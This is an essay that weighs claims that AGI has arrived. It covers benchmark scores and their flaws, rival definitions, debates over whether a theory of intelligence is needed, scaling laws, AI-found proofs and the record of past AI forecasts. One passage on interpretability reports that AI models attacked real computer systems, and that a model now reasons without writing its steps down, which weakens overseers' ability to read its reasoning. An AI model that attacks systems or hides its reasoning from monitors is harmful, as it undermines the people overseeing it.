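OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was less cautious. He welcomed journalists to the AGI era and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Neither of them gave a definition or named a test that would settle the matter, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, therefore compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Its report includes these scores:

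| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks using typed commands | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |

These percentages don't show how close Astra is to human level unless they are compared with people's scores on the same tests. Ordinary people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's 62.7% is below what people can do. Hardly anyone could match its 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, because nobody is an expert in so many subjects.

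The Society found large gaps in the evidence. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't account for. Nobody had directly evaluated Astra on various other abilities that researchers proposed as signs of general intelligence.

Some proposed tests are much closer to ordinary life than the benchmarks companies report. In the coffee test, a robot has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the robot student test, a machine has to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test, in which machines must be able to do the jobs people do for a living. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success in at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Tests like these are slow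 and expensive, but they are harder to pass with one narrow skill.

The Society also warns against treating the achievements of several systems as those of one. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

Other results made Astra look less exceptional. TNW reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave it 61 on an index of general ability, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra had improved at long office tasks but had become worse at some others, including scientific programming.

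### Why a high score can mislead

Landgrebe and Smith think high benchmark scores are poor evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects. AI companies regularly reported their results on it, and the best models scored about 80%, but OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

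A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look worse than it is, while a leaked answer makes it look better. OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set.

Leaks can make a big difference. If a model has memorised a fraction *c* of the answers and can solve a fraction *p* of the remaining problems, it scores

$$c+(1-c)\,p$$

A model that has memorised half the answers to a test and can solve 40% of the remaining problems scores 70%. Leading models scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes private code, when it came out, whereas similar models scored more than 70% on the older SWE-bench test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer problems are also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference.

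Companies can also raise a score by choosing what to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good and each rating has a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. The top-rated version also tends to be the one that suits the voters' tastes, which may have little to do with correctness.

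These are examples of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A school that wants better exam results can teach the subject well or drill its pupils on past papers. The results may improve either way, so they become a less reliable sign of what the pupils know.

New test items are the best protection against memorised answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether the model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen older flaws in training, OpenAI built another version from flaws that had become known in the previous three months. ARC Prize scored Astra on games outside its public set. OpenAI could have trained Astra on similar games, which would help with the format, but the model still had to work out the rules of each new game. Memorisation also cannot explain the new mathematical proofs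 of 2026.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that faulty tests don't support their claim that AGI is impossible. They say only that the faults weaken the evidence for general intelligence. That is true of the tests they examined, but the faults don't explain success on new problems. Such success shows that models have real abilities, though people still have to find out how far each ability extends.

### How the definition decides the verdict

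People who agree about all these results can still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, because they define it differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that a system can be general without being very good. The first large language models were clumsy but general, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only at arithmetic, so by his definition AGI arrived several years ago. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than we do from much less reading, a standard today's models don't meet.

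| What counts as AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Doing many things without specific training for them (Agüera y Arcas) | Reached by 2023 |
| Working for days in one field under close supervision (Forrester) | Reached with Astra |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Reached in its games, unproven elsewhere |
| Matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | 57% in 2025, with no score for Astra |
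| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not shown |
| Learning better than people from much less data (Bach) | Not reached |

The second standard comes from *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester. A system can meet it while working in only one field, so it is hard to see what makes such a system general.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", a far higher standard than the one Brockman seems to have had in mind. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from real occupations, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) notes that the company reported no GDPval result for Astra. The announcement of the AGI era therefore lacked the evidence most relevant to OpenAI's own definition.

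Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, argue that people choose definitions to suit their own interests. They mention a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. That definition may be useful in a contract, but it doesn't measure intelligence, since a simple machine could make more money than a very clever one. Brockman told journalists that the term no longer played a role in the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. Hanna and Bender are right to be suspicious of such flexible definitions, but researchers can still test a precise claim, such as whether a machine does a particular job as well as people do.

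Astra's results don't establish that it can do nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can. They are strongest on tasks with clear goals and answers that a computer can check, and much of what people do isn't like that. Huxiu describes an AI system that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. It fell behind on the rent, approved time off without accounting for the consequences, and lost $62,000 in four months. Many new shops lose money under human managers too, so a fair test would give people and machines similar shops and compare the results over a year or more.

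## Whether a theory of intelligence must come before the machine

Some people who think human-level machines can be built have argued that nobody can build one without first explaining what intelligence is. If they are right, the makers of a machine that could run a shop for a year as well as a person would be able to explain how it did so. McCarthy leaned towards this view but allowed for exceptions. Deutsch and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, have defended stricter versions of it.

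### Deutsch on creativity

Deutsch's 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* begins with his argument from physics that a program with all the brain's abilities must exist. But the argument doesn't help anyone write the program. Deutsch thinks programmers lack a theory of what he calls creativity, the ability to produce new explanations.

To specify a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, you can list every temperature with its conversion or give the programmer a rule: multiply by nine, divide by five and add 32. Now suppose you want a program that produces an explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that seems to hold galaxies together, that a physics journal would publish. A list of acceptable explanations would be useless, because you would have had to think of them yourself and none would be new. You would need to give the programmer a method for creating explanations, and nobody knows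 one.

Deutsch also denies that a machine could become creative by extrapolating from experience. He had seen years starting with 19 on thousands of calendars, but the change to 20 didn't surprise him, because he understood how people number years. Following Popper, he thinks people guess at explanations and then criticise them. Deutsch (2019) adds that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create explanations in fundamentally the same way. So he doesn't regard better pattern-finding programs as steps towards AGI. In a talk that Siskin summarises in *Knowledge Creation and AI*, Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. He thought a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone ever had.

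Deutsch is right that nobody can specify creativity with a list. But developers can train a machine by having people judge its results, which is often easier than producing them. Deutsch objected that nobody could automate the judging without already having a program as intelligent as the judge. In mathematics, though, people have automated judging, since a program can check a proof without being able to find one. In other fields, human judges are slow and expensive, which makes training harder but not impossible.

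### Yudkowsky's parable

In *Artificial Addition*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a world in which people add numbers by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators are lookup tables that experts fill with facts like "seven plus six equals thirteen". The tables only cover numbers up to a hundred, so adding 200 and 200 produces an error message.

Everyone in this world has a plan for building a better calculator. Some want to enter more facts, while others want a calculator that learns by observing apples, reads the web or evolves. One person says Gödel's theorem shows that the brain must use quantum physics to add, and another says calculators only handle labels and never really add. These all parody real positions on AI. Nobody tries to find out what addition is, although anyone who knew how to carry a one could write a program to add numbers of any length.

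Yudkowsky concludes that clever ways around ignorance fail, because people who don't understand a problem can't see the obstacles. He compares them to people who shoot blindfolded at a distant target and insist that nobody can prove they will miss.

He also gives a real example, the problem of withdrawing a conclusion when new evidence arrives. If your burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but if you then learn that there was a small earthquake, there probably wasn't. Suppose burglars and earthquakes each come on one night in a thousand, independently of each other, and either will set off the alarm, but nothing else will. When the alarm goes off, the chance that there is a burglar is about one in two. When you hear about the earthquake, it falls back to one in a thousand. Researchers had invented dozens of logics for this problem without solving it. Judea Pearl's insight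 was to use networks of probabilities, which give the right answer without special rules.

But the parable has aged badly in one respect. Language models combine two of the plans it presents as hopeless, learning from the web and training neural networks "to do things without knowing how they do them". Only a few years ago, people were mocking these models because they couldn't reliably multiply numbers (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*), but models of the same general kind now prove theorems.

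Researchers have even produced artificial addition by training. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described a small network that they had trained to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. There are 12,769 such sums. They trained the network on about 30% of them, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. Nobody had given it a method. When the researchers examined it, they found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the angles with a formula from trigonometry:

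$$\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$$

The researchers had to know what addition is to check their network's answers, but they didn't know how the network would add until they had built it and examined how it worked.

Training also differs from shooting blindfolded because the training program calculates, after every prediction, how far off it was and in which direction. A language model that gives the right word a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.1 has measurably improved, whereas a lookup table either contains the answer to 200 plus 200 or doesn't. The model's developers can therefore make progress towards a target they couldn't describe, though it could be the wrong target if predicting text well turns out to be different from being intelligent.

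### LeCun and the AAAI survey

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, expects people to build human-level machines, but not by making language models bigger.

One of his arguments is that a language model writes one word at a time. Suppose each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course for good. Then the probability that an answer of *n* words stays on course is

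$$(1-e)^n$$

If *e* is 1%, this is 37% for a hundred words and 0.004% for a thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes that models can't fix their mistakes. In practice they can check what they have written and start again, and in 2026 they produced correct proofs hundreds of pages long.

LeCun has a better argument about data. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves. The total is roughly 10¹⁵ bytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. He infers that people learn most of what they know about the world by watching it and acting in it. He wants machines to learn to predict how a simplified description of a scene will change. A driver, for example, needs to predict that the car ahead will turn, but not how the leaves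 on the trees will move. If LeCun is right, that would help explain why robots lag behind chatbots. However, people who are born blind receive almost none of this visual data and are no less intelligent, so the number of bytes can't be what matters most.

Many researchers shared his doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey in March 2025 that asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Of 475 respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Most were academics, and all had chosen to take part, so they may not represent the whole field. They were also judging the approaches of the time, before the mathematical results of 2026.

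LeCun and the survey give little support to the claim that building human-level machine intelligence requires understanding intelligence. LeCun asks for a better way of learning, which someone could find by experiment. A survey respondent who expected researchers to find the missing method by accident would have given the same answer as Deutsch.

### What the makers know

The companies that build language models know a procedure for building them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that their many techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from a simpler, less interpretable process, "training a compressor". A good predictor can compress text by giving short codes to likely words. A word with a probability of 1/2 needs one binary digit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 needs ten. So a model that predicts better can store the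 same text in less space. This describes what developers train a model to do, but it doesn't explain why a machine trained this way can also reason.

They also know some regularities, the most important of which concern log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the usual measure of error in predicting the next word, averaged over a text, so lower is better. If a model gave two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity over them would be (0.69 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.5.

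A scaling law predicts this error from the size of the model and the amount of training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the following law to the results of several hundred training runs:

$$L=1.69+\frac{406}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of words, or pieces of words, in the training text. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion words, the predicted error is 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Multiplying both by ten takes a hundred times as much computation and lowers the predicted error to 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in computation lowers it only to 1.75. No increase can take it below 1.69, which is the law's estimate of how unpredictable the text is.

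Such laws are useful because a company can test a design on small models before it pays for a large one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says that the error can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But a scaling law isn't a theory of intelligence, because it describes a regularity without explaining its cause.

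A scaling law also applies only to the methods and data that produced it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured how well each model predicted code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. Until February 2026 the log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year. Since then it has fallen by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of code used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. From the formula above, one would expect a slowdown instead, since each further increase in size achieves less.

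This may not mean that anyone has made a fundamental discovery. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary improvements at once in a model it finished around March 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

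Improvements of this kind needn't come from deeper theory. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the progress therefore came from getting better at collecting and filtering text.

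A more serious limitation of the laws is that they predict a model's average error, not what it will be able to do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same error after pretraining. On an index of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because OpenAI had trained o3 further with rewards. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of error. Anyone who understands addition can tell which sums a lookup table will get wrong before trying them, but no one could say in advance which theorems a model would prove when its error reached a certain level.

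### What they do not know

The makers know much less about the mechanisms inside their models. Anthropic's interpretability team writes on its website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". For years the team mainly aimed to change this by breaking a network into parts that people can interpret and describing how the parts work together.

One obstacle is that a single unit often seems to have several unrelated functions. A unit in a well-known image network responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks with more concepts than units have to store several concepts in the same units, and they trained additional networks to separate the concepts.

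On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had changed direction to concentrate on work that can make models safer within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but it was making good progress in translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, although the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

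Safety work had also become more urgent. Developers can often catch a problem by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing anything down. Anthropic's models had also attacked real computer systems, and investigators needed to know why. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to solving particular problems.

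These are decisions about priorities, so they don't show that nobody will ever understand these networks. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Almost no units in the last layer of one old image network made sense to them, but he attributes this to faults in its design and to weak tools. He finds that with ordinary improvements to the design, 99–100% of the units in that layer are easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that most units in language models with up to trillions of weights are now understandable too.

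Even if Cammarata is right, knowing what each unit responds to is only a start, because it doesn't show how the units work together. Someone can look up every word of a contract and still not see how clause 4 cancels clause 19. His account, like Anthropic's, also describes networks that people had already built and whose mechanisms they are still working out.

### What became of formal reasoning

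Formal reasoning has become important again, but in a different role from the one McCarthy gave it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of the most striking results, which concerns the Riemann zeta function. The function's zeros, the places where it equals zero, determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all the zeros lie exactly in the middle of a certain strip, at 1/2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie above 7/8.

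As a result, the number of primes below *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). When *x* is 10²⁴, that is about 10²¹, or 5% of the number of primes. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved the full hypothesis, which lowers the bound to roughly 10¹².

The work on OpenAI's theorem divides up like this:

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Posed the underlying problem | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 |
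| Developed the two methods that the proof combines | Earlier mathematicians |
| Found the 199-page argument | OpenAI's model |
| Defined the zeta function in a formal language | Contributors to Mathlib, a shared library for the proof checker Lean |
| Verified the proof | Lean |

Lean checks that every step of a proof follows exact rules. It is very good at the part of reasoning that logic describes well. Bar-Hillel asked in 1958 how a machine would pick out the relevant facts from millions, and researchers in logical AI never found a satisfactory way. In this case a trained network did it, though nobody had written down how to tell a promising idea in number theory from a useless one.

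People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intend. If someone defined "prime" in a way that included the number 9, Lean would accept correct proofs about the wrong numbers. The statement for the zeta function is fairly easy to check because it is only nine lines long. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By 10 October, three proofs had already been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, which shows how useful machine checking is.

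Models can find proofs without using a formal language. In 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs written in ordinary mathematical English. Models can now also translate such proofs into formal language, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that this ability is changing mathematics. McCarthy had expected people to formalise knowledge so that machines could reason, but machines that learned to reason from ordinary text now do some of the formalising.

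OpenAI's release was part of a much larger wave. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the record for one year was four. AI did more than find counterexamples, which one might hope to discover by trying a huge number of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

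These results are hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can build a creative machine without a theory of creativity. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick of his own that replaces one kind of geometrical object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he thought could not be further apart, and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

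Deutsch could answer that people chose the problems, since OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 of them. He told The Decoder that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, and that science begins with someone seeing a problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked him to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. No model has done it, so by this standard he has not been refuted. But in 2012 he had said that a program that found one publishable explanation of dark matter would presumably be an AGI "and then some", without requiring it to choose the question. A proof differs from an explanation of dark matter because it doesn't have to fit any observations. Still, finding a proof often takes the kind of guessing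 and criticism that he thought nobody could program without a theory, and the people who trained these models had no such theory.

### Flight, steam and fission

People on both sides like to compare AI with earlier inventions. Flight is the favourite. In 1901 the Wright brothers' glider lifted much less than they expected. They had used a standard formula,

$$L=k\,S\,V^2\,C$$

where *L* is the lift in pounds, *S* the wing's area in square feet, *V* the speed in miles an hour, and *C* a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. Engineers had long taken *k* to be 0.005. The Wrights' experiments implied a value of about 0.0033. For a 300-square-foot wing at 20 miles an hour with *C* at 0.5, the old value predicts 300 pounds of lift and the new one only 198, which could decide whether a glider carries its pilot. The brothers tested some 200 wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel and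 flew a powered aircraft in 1903.

The Wright brothers had no theory of why wings lift. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were working one out in those years, but it reached engineers only later. The Wrights had a formula with carefully measured constants, much as AI developers have scaling laws. Their success counts against the claim that a theory must come first, but also against the idea that inventors can do without measurement and careful thought.

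With steam the gap was much longer. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, and Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines in 1824. Carnot's work led to the result that no engine can turn more than a certain fraction of its heat into work:

$$1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

Here *T*ₕ and *T*꜀ are the temperatures of its hot and cold parts, measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100 °C and a cold part at 20 °C, this is 1 − 293/373, or 21%. Newcomen's engine was less than 1% efficient. The theory came too late to help him, but later engineers learned from it how much they could improve their engines and that they should make the hot part hotter. Rudolf Diesel had it in mind when he designed his engine in the 1890s.

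Other inventions did need theory first. No one would have built a nuclear reactor by trial and error, because physicists had no reason to try until they knew about neutrons and fission. Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to make gold from other metals without a correct theory of what metals are, and they failed.

Inventors did well without a theory when partial success could guide them. A glider that stays up for ten seconds is better than one that stays up for five, and a poor steam engine still pumps some water. An alchemist who was no closer to gold than the year before had no partial success to improve on. Language models are like gliders in this respect, because each generation has been more useful than the last and developers can measure the difference.

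But progress by one measure doesn't always lead to the goal. Deutsch wrote in 2012 that expecting AGI without first understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough. The comparison doesn't fit language models well, because as they got better at predicting text, they also learned to write programs, explain jokes and prove theorems. They may still get stuck before they can do everything people can, in which case Deutsch would be right about the abilities they still lacked.

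### What understanding is still wanted for

Even if nobody needs a theory of intelligence to build a human-level machine, the most pressing reason to want such a theory is reliability. An engineer who knows why a bridge stands can calculate whether it will hold a lorry heavier than any that has crossed it. Language model developers mostly have to test their model and hope that new situations resemble the tests. If they understood its mechanisms, they could look for the cause of a bad answer and predict where else the same fault would appear. Lindsey wants this kind of knowledge when he asks what a model was "thinking" as it attacked a computer system, or how a new round of training will change its behaviour.

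A theory might also make learning much more efficient. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs, so a better method must exist. Developers have no equivalent of Carnot's formula for calculating how little data would be enough, so they can't say whether today's methods are close to the limit or, like Newcomen's engine, far from it.

Mathematicians have their own reason to want understanding. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if people understood the new ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's papers, they would find many new uses for them, some practical. A proof that only a machine can follow still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't give anyone those ideas. Aaronson adds that people could leave the understanding to AI as well, if they were happy to.

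Some people also want to know how the human mind works, which was a large part of what drew McCarthy to the subject. A trained network is much easier to study than a brain, because researchers can read every weight, switch off any part and run the same input again. But what they find may not be true of people. Nanda and his colleagues found out exactly how their network adds, and its method relies on cosines, which a child adding seven and eight on her fingers presumably doesn't use.

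## How past predictions of success and failure fared

Many arguments about human-level machines include forecasts, and some of those forecasts are now old enough to check. Their accuracy helps us judge how much to trust confident claims today, including claims that such a machine is impossible.

### Taking a prediction apart

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, treat any statement about future AI that could turn out false as a prediction. They sort predictions into four types:

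| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Timeline | A machine will pass Turing's test by 2000 |
| Scenario | If someone builds a human-level machine that is cheap to run and easy to copy, many people will lose their jobs |
| Plan | People can build AI by scanning a brain and simulating it |
| General claim about AI | Nobody can build AI without a new understanding of knowledge (Deutsch) |

They then ask whether the prediction rests on a model of causes, a trend, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument or just somebody's judgement. They also look for hidden assumptions, for example by asking whether a trend would have held if history had gone a little differently. Computing power would probably still have grown exponentially in most versions of the past fifty years. Robin Hanson's pattern deserves less trust. He dated the next great revolution, probably AI, from the timing of earlier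 ones such as farming and industry, but the ancient Greeks might have started a small industrial revolution, which would have changed the dates completely.

Expert judgement is most reliable when experts quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in twenty years may have retired by then. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. When dates after 2100 were left out, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 years for everyone else's. Over a third of the forecasters expected AI 15 to 25 years after they made their forecasts, and the forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

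Forecasts based on a measured trend did better. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the growth of computing power to make detailed predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers checked 172 of his statements, and 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues found this impressive because many of the statements were very specific. But a review that Kurzweil commissioned counted 127 of 147 (86%) as correct. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his model deserved more trust than his judgement.

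### Right direction, wrong date

Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, given what people knew at the time. Its four signatories included both Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. The signatories knew what computers could do and divided the problem sensibly into parts.

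Their confidence seems to have come from having often solved hard problems by starting with a simple model and adding to it. Intelligence looked like another such problem, but being able to describe a little of how people use language didn't mean they could describe the rest. The IBM computer's small memory was also a warning sign. It held 73,728 binary digits, while Turing had thought a program might need up to a billion to pass for a person.

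The 1955 Dartmouth proposal aimed, among other things, to get machines to use language and to solve problems that only people could then solve. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet completed the proposal's tasks. Machines can now use language and solve such problems, but they learned to through training, without anyone first describing these abilities precisely. The proposal was right about what machines could do, but wrong by decades about the date and mostly wrong about the method.

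Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Herbert Simon's forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. He also expected a computer to discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Simon (1998) recalled in an email that he and Newell had made four predictions at a conference in 1957 and published them the following year.

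Simon based his predictions on the speed of recent progress. One computer was designing small electric motors, another played checkers fairly well, and a third had composed music. But ten years later the best chess programs were still well below master level, according to AGIRecord, a website that collects failed forecasts. Dr. Dobb's reports that Newell and Simon's program, designed to imitate grandmasters, took more than an hour per move. No computer beat the world champion until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Machines have now proved important new theorems, but most of the famous ones date from 2026.

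Simon's reason was weak because each of those early programs did a single job, and making a program better at checkers didn't help anyone design motors. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy gave another explanation for such forecasts. The inventors of the General Problem Solver, who included Simon, believed that every kind of problem-solving would fit into their system. McCarthy wrote that computers might have met the deadlines if that had been true.

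In 1965 Simon forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. They still can't. Turing was more careful in 1950, when he predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool interrogators 30% of the time in a five-minute conversation. His date was too early, but he had chosen an ability that people could test, and in 2024 GPT-4 did much better than he had predicted.

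### Right about the method, wrong about machines

In 1965 Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade. He noticed that AI projects tended to begin with quick successes and bold claims, then run into unexpected difficulties and stall. He also argued that people rely on unconscious processes and context, which the programs of the day couldn't handle.

Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", but point out that there was little reason to believe them in 1965. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI, and he contradicted nearly everyone who had one. The Dartmouth group should have been more reliable by every reasonable measure. Credentials were therefore a poor guide in this case, although most outsiders' predictions fail too.

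Dreyfus went wrong when he generalized from the programs he had studied to all digital computers. He suggested that computers might be near the limit of what they could do, and that nobody could do anything directly towards building an intelligent machine. He later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues think his 1965 paper strongly suggests a limit.

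In 1967 Mac Hack, a chess program from MIT, beat Dreyfus, to the delight of AI researchers. The game proved little, because Dreyfus was only an amateur and good programs were still a long way off, as he had said. *ComputerChess History* reports that in the early 1980s only the best computers played at master level. By about 1990, computers sold in ordinary shops did too. Dreyfus was right that these programs didn't see what mattered in a position as a grandmaster does, but he was wrong to think that they had to do so to play well.

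The mathematician James Lighthill made a similar criticism in a 1973 report for Britain's Science Research Council, which had to decide which AI projects to fund. He described the report as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading about AI and discussing it with researchers. He approved in principle of practical automation and of computer models of the brain, but thought all the work in between, which he called building robots, was worthwhile only if it contributed to one of these.

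One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion. In chess, a player has about 35 legal moves, so looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences (35⁴), and looking six moves ahead, about 1.8 billion. Programs for reasoning about the world faced the same problem, and usually succeeded only if people gave them detailed knowledge of the subject.

McCarthy replied that Lighthill had left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study how information and problem-solving work in people, animals and machines. He also said researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, though he admitted that some had briefly been too optimistic about overcoming it.

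Lighthill was right about the programs he examined. His report gave a fair reason not to expect results soon, but it didn't rule out better ways to search. AlphaGo later reduced the number of move sequences it had to search in Go by learning which moves were worth considering.

McCarthy's reply also contains forecasts. Lighthill had complained that chess programs played only like experienced amateurs. McCarthy said that if they hadn't improved on this by 1978, he would lose a £250 bet and be disappointed but "not extremely surprised". He lost the bet that year, when the chess master David Levy beat the best program of the time. McCarthy also thought that master-level play would probably require programs that could represent general patterns on the board. But by 2007 he wrote that anyone could buy a machine that played at that level mainly by brute force. Like Dreyfus, he had wrongly assumed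 that a machine would need what people need.

He was wrong about learning too. He reported that most AI researchers thought they needed better ways of representing knowledge before machines could make substantial progress in learning it for themselves. Neural networks have since learned a great deal, and researchers are still trying to find out how the networks represent what they have learned.

### Refusing to give a date

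McCarthy never gave a date for human-level AI, only a range of 5 to 500 years, because he thought it needed new ideas. Armstrong and colleagues similarly distinguish grind from insight. Grind is work that will succeed if people put in enough effort, like building a railway, and they can often estimate how long it will take. Nobody can schedule an insight this way. Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis as an example, asking how anyone could predict when it would be solved. In 2014 nobody could have known that Levent Alpöge would prove it with Anthropic's models in November 2026.

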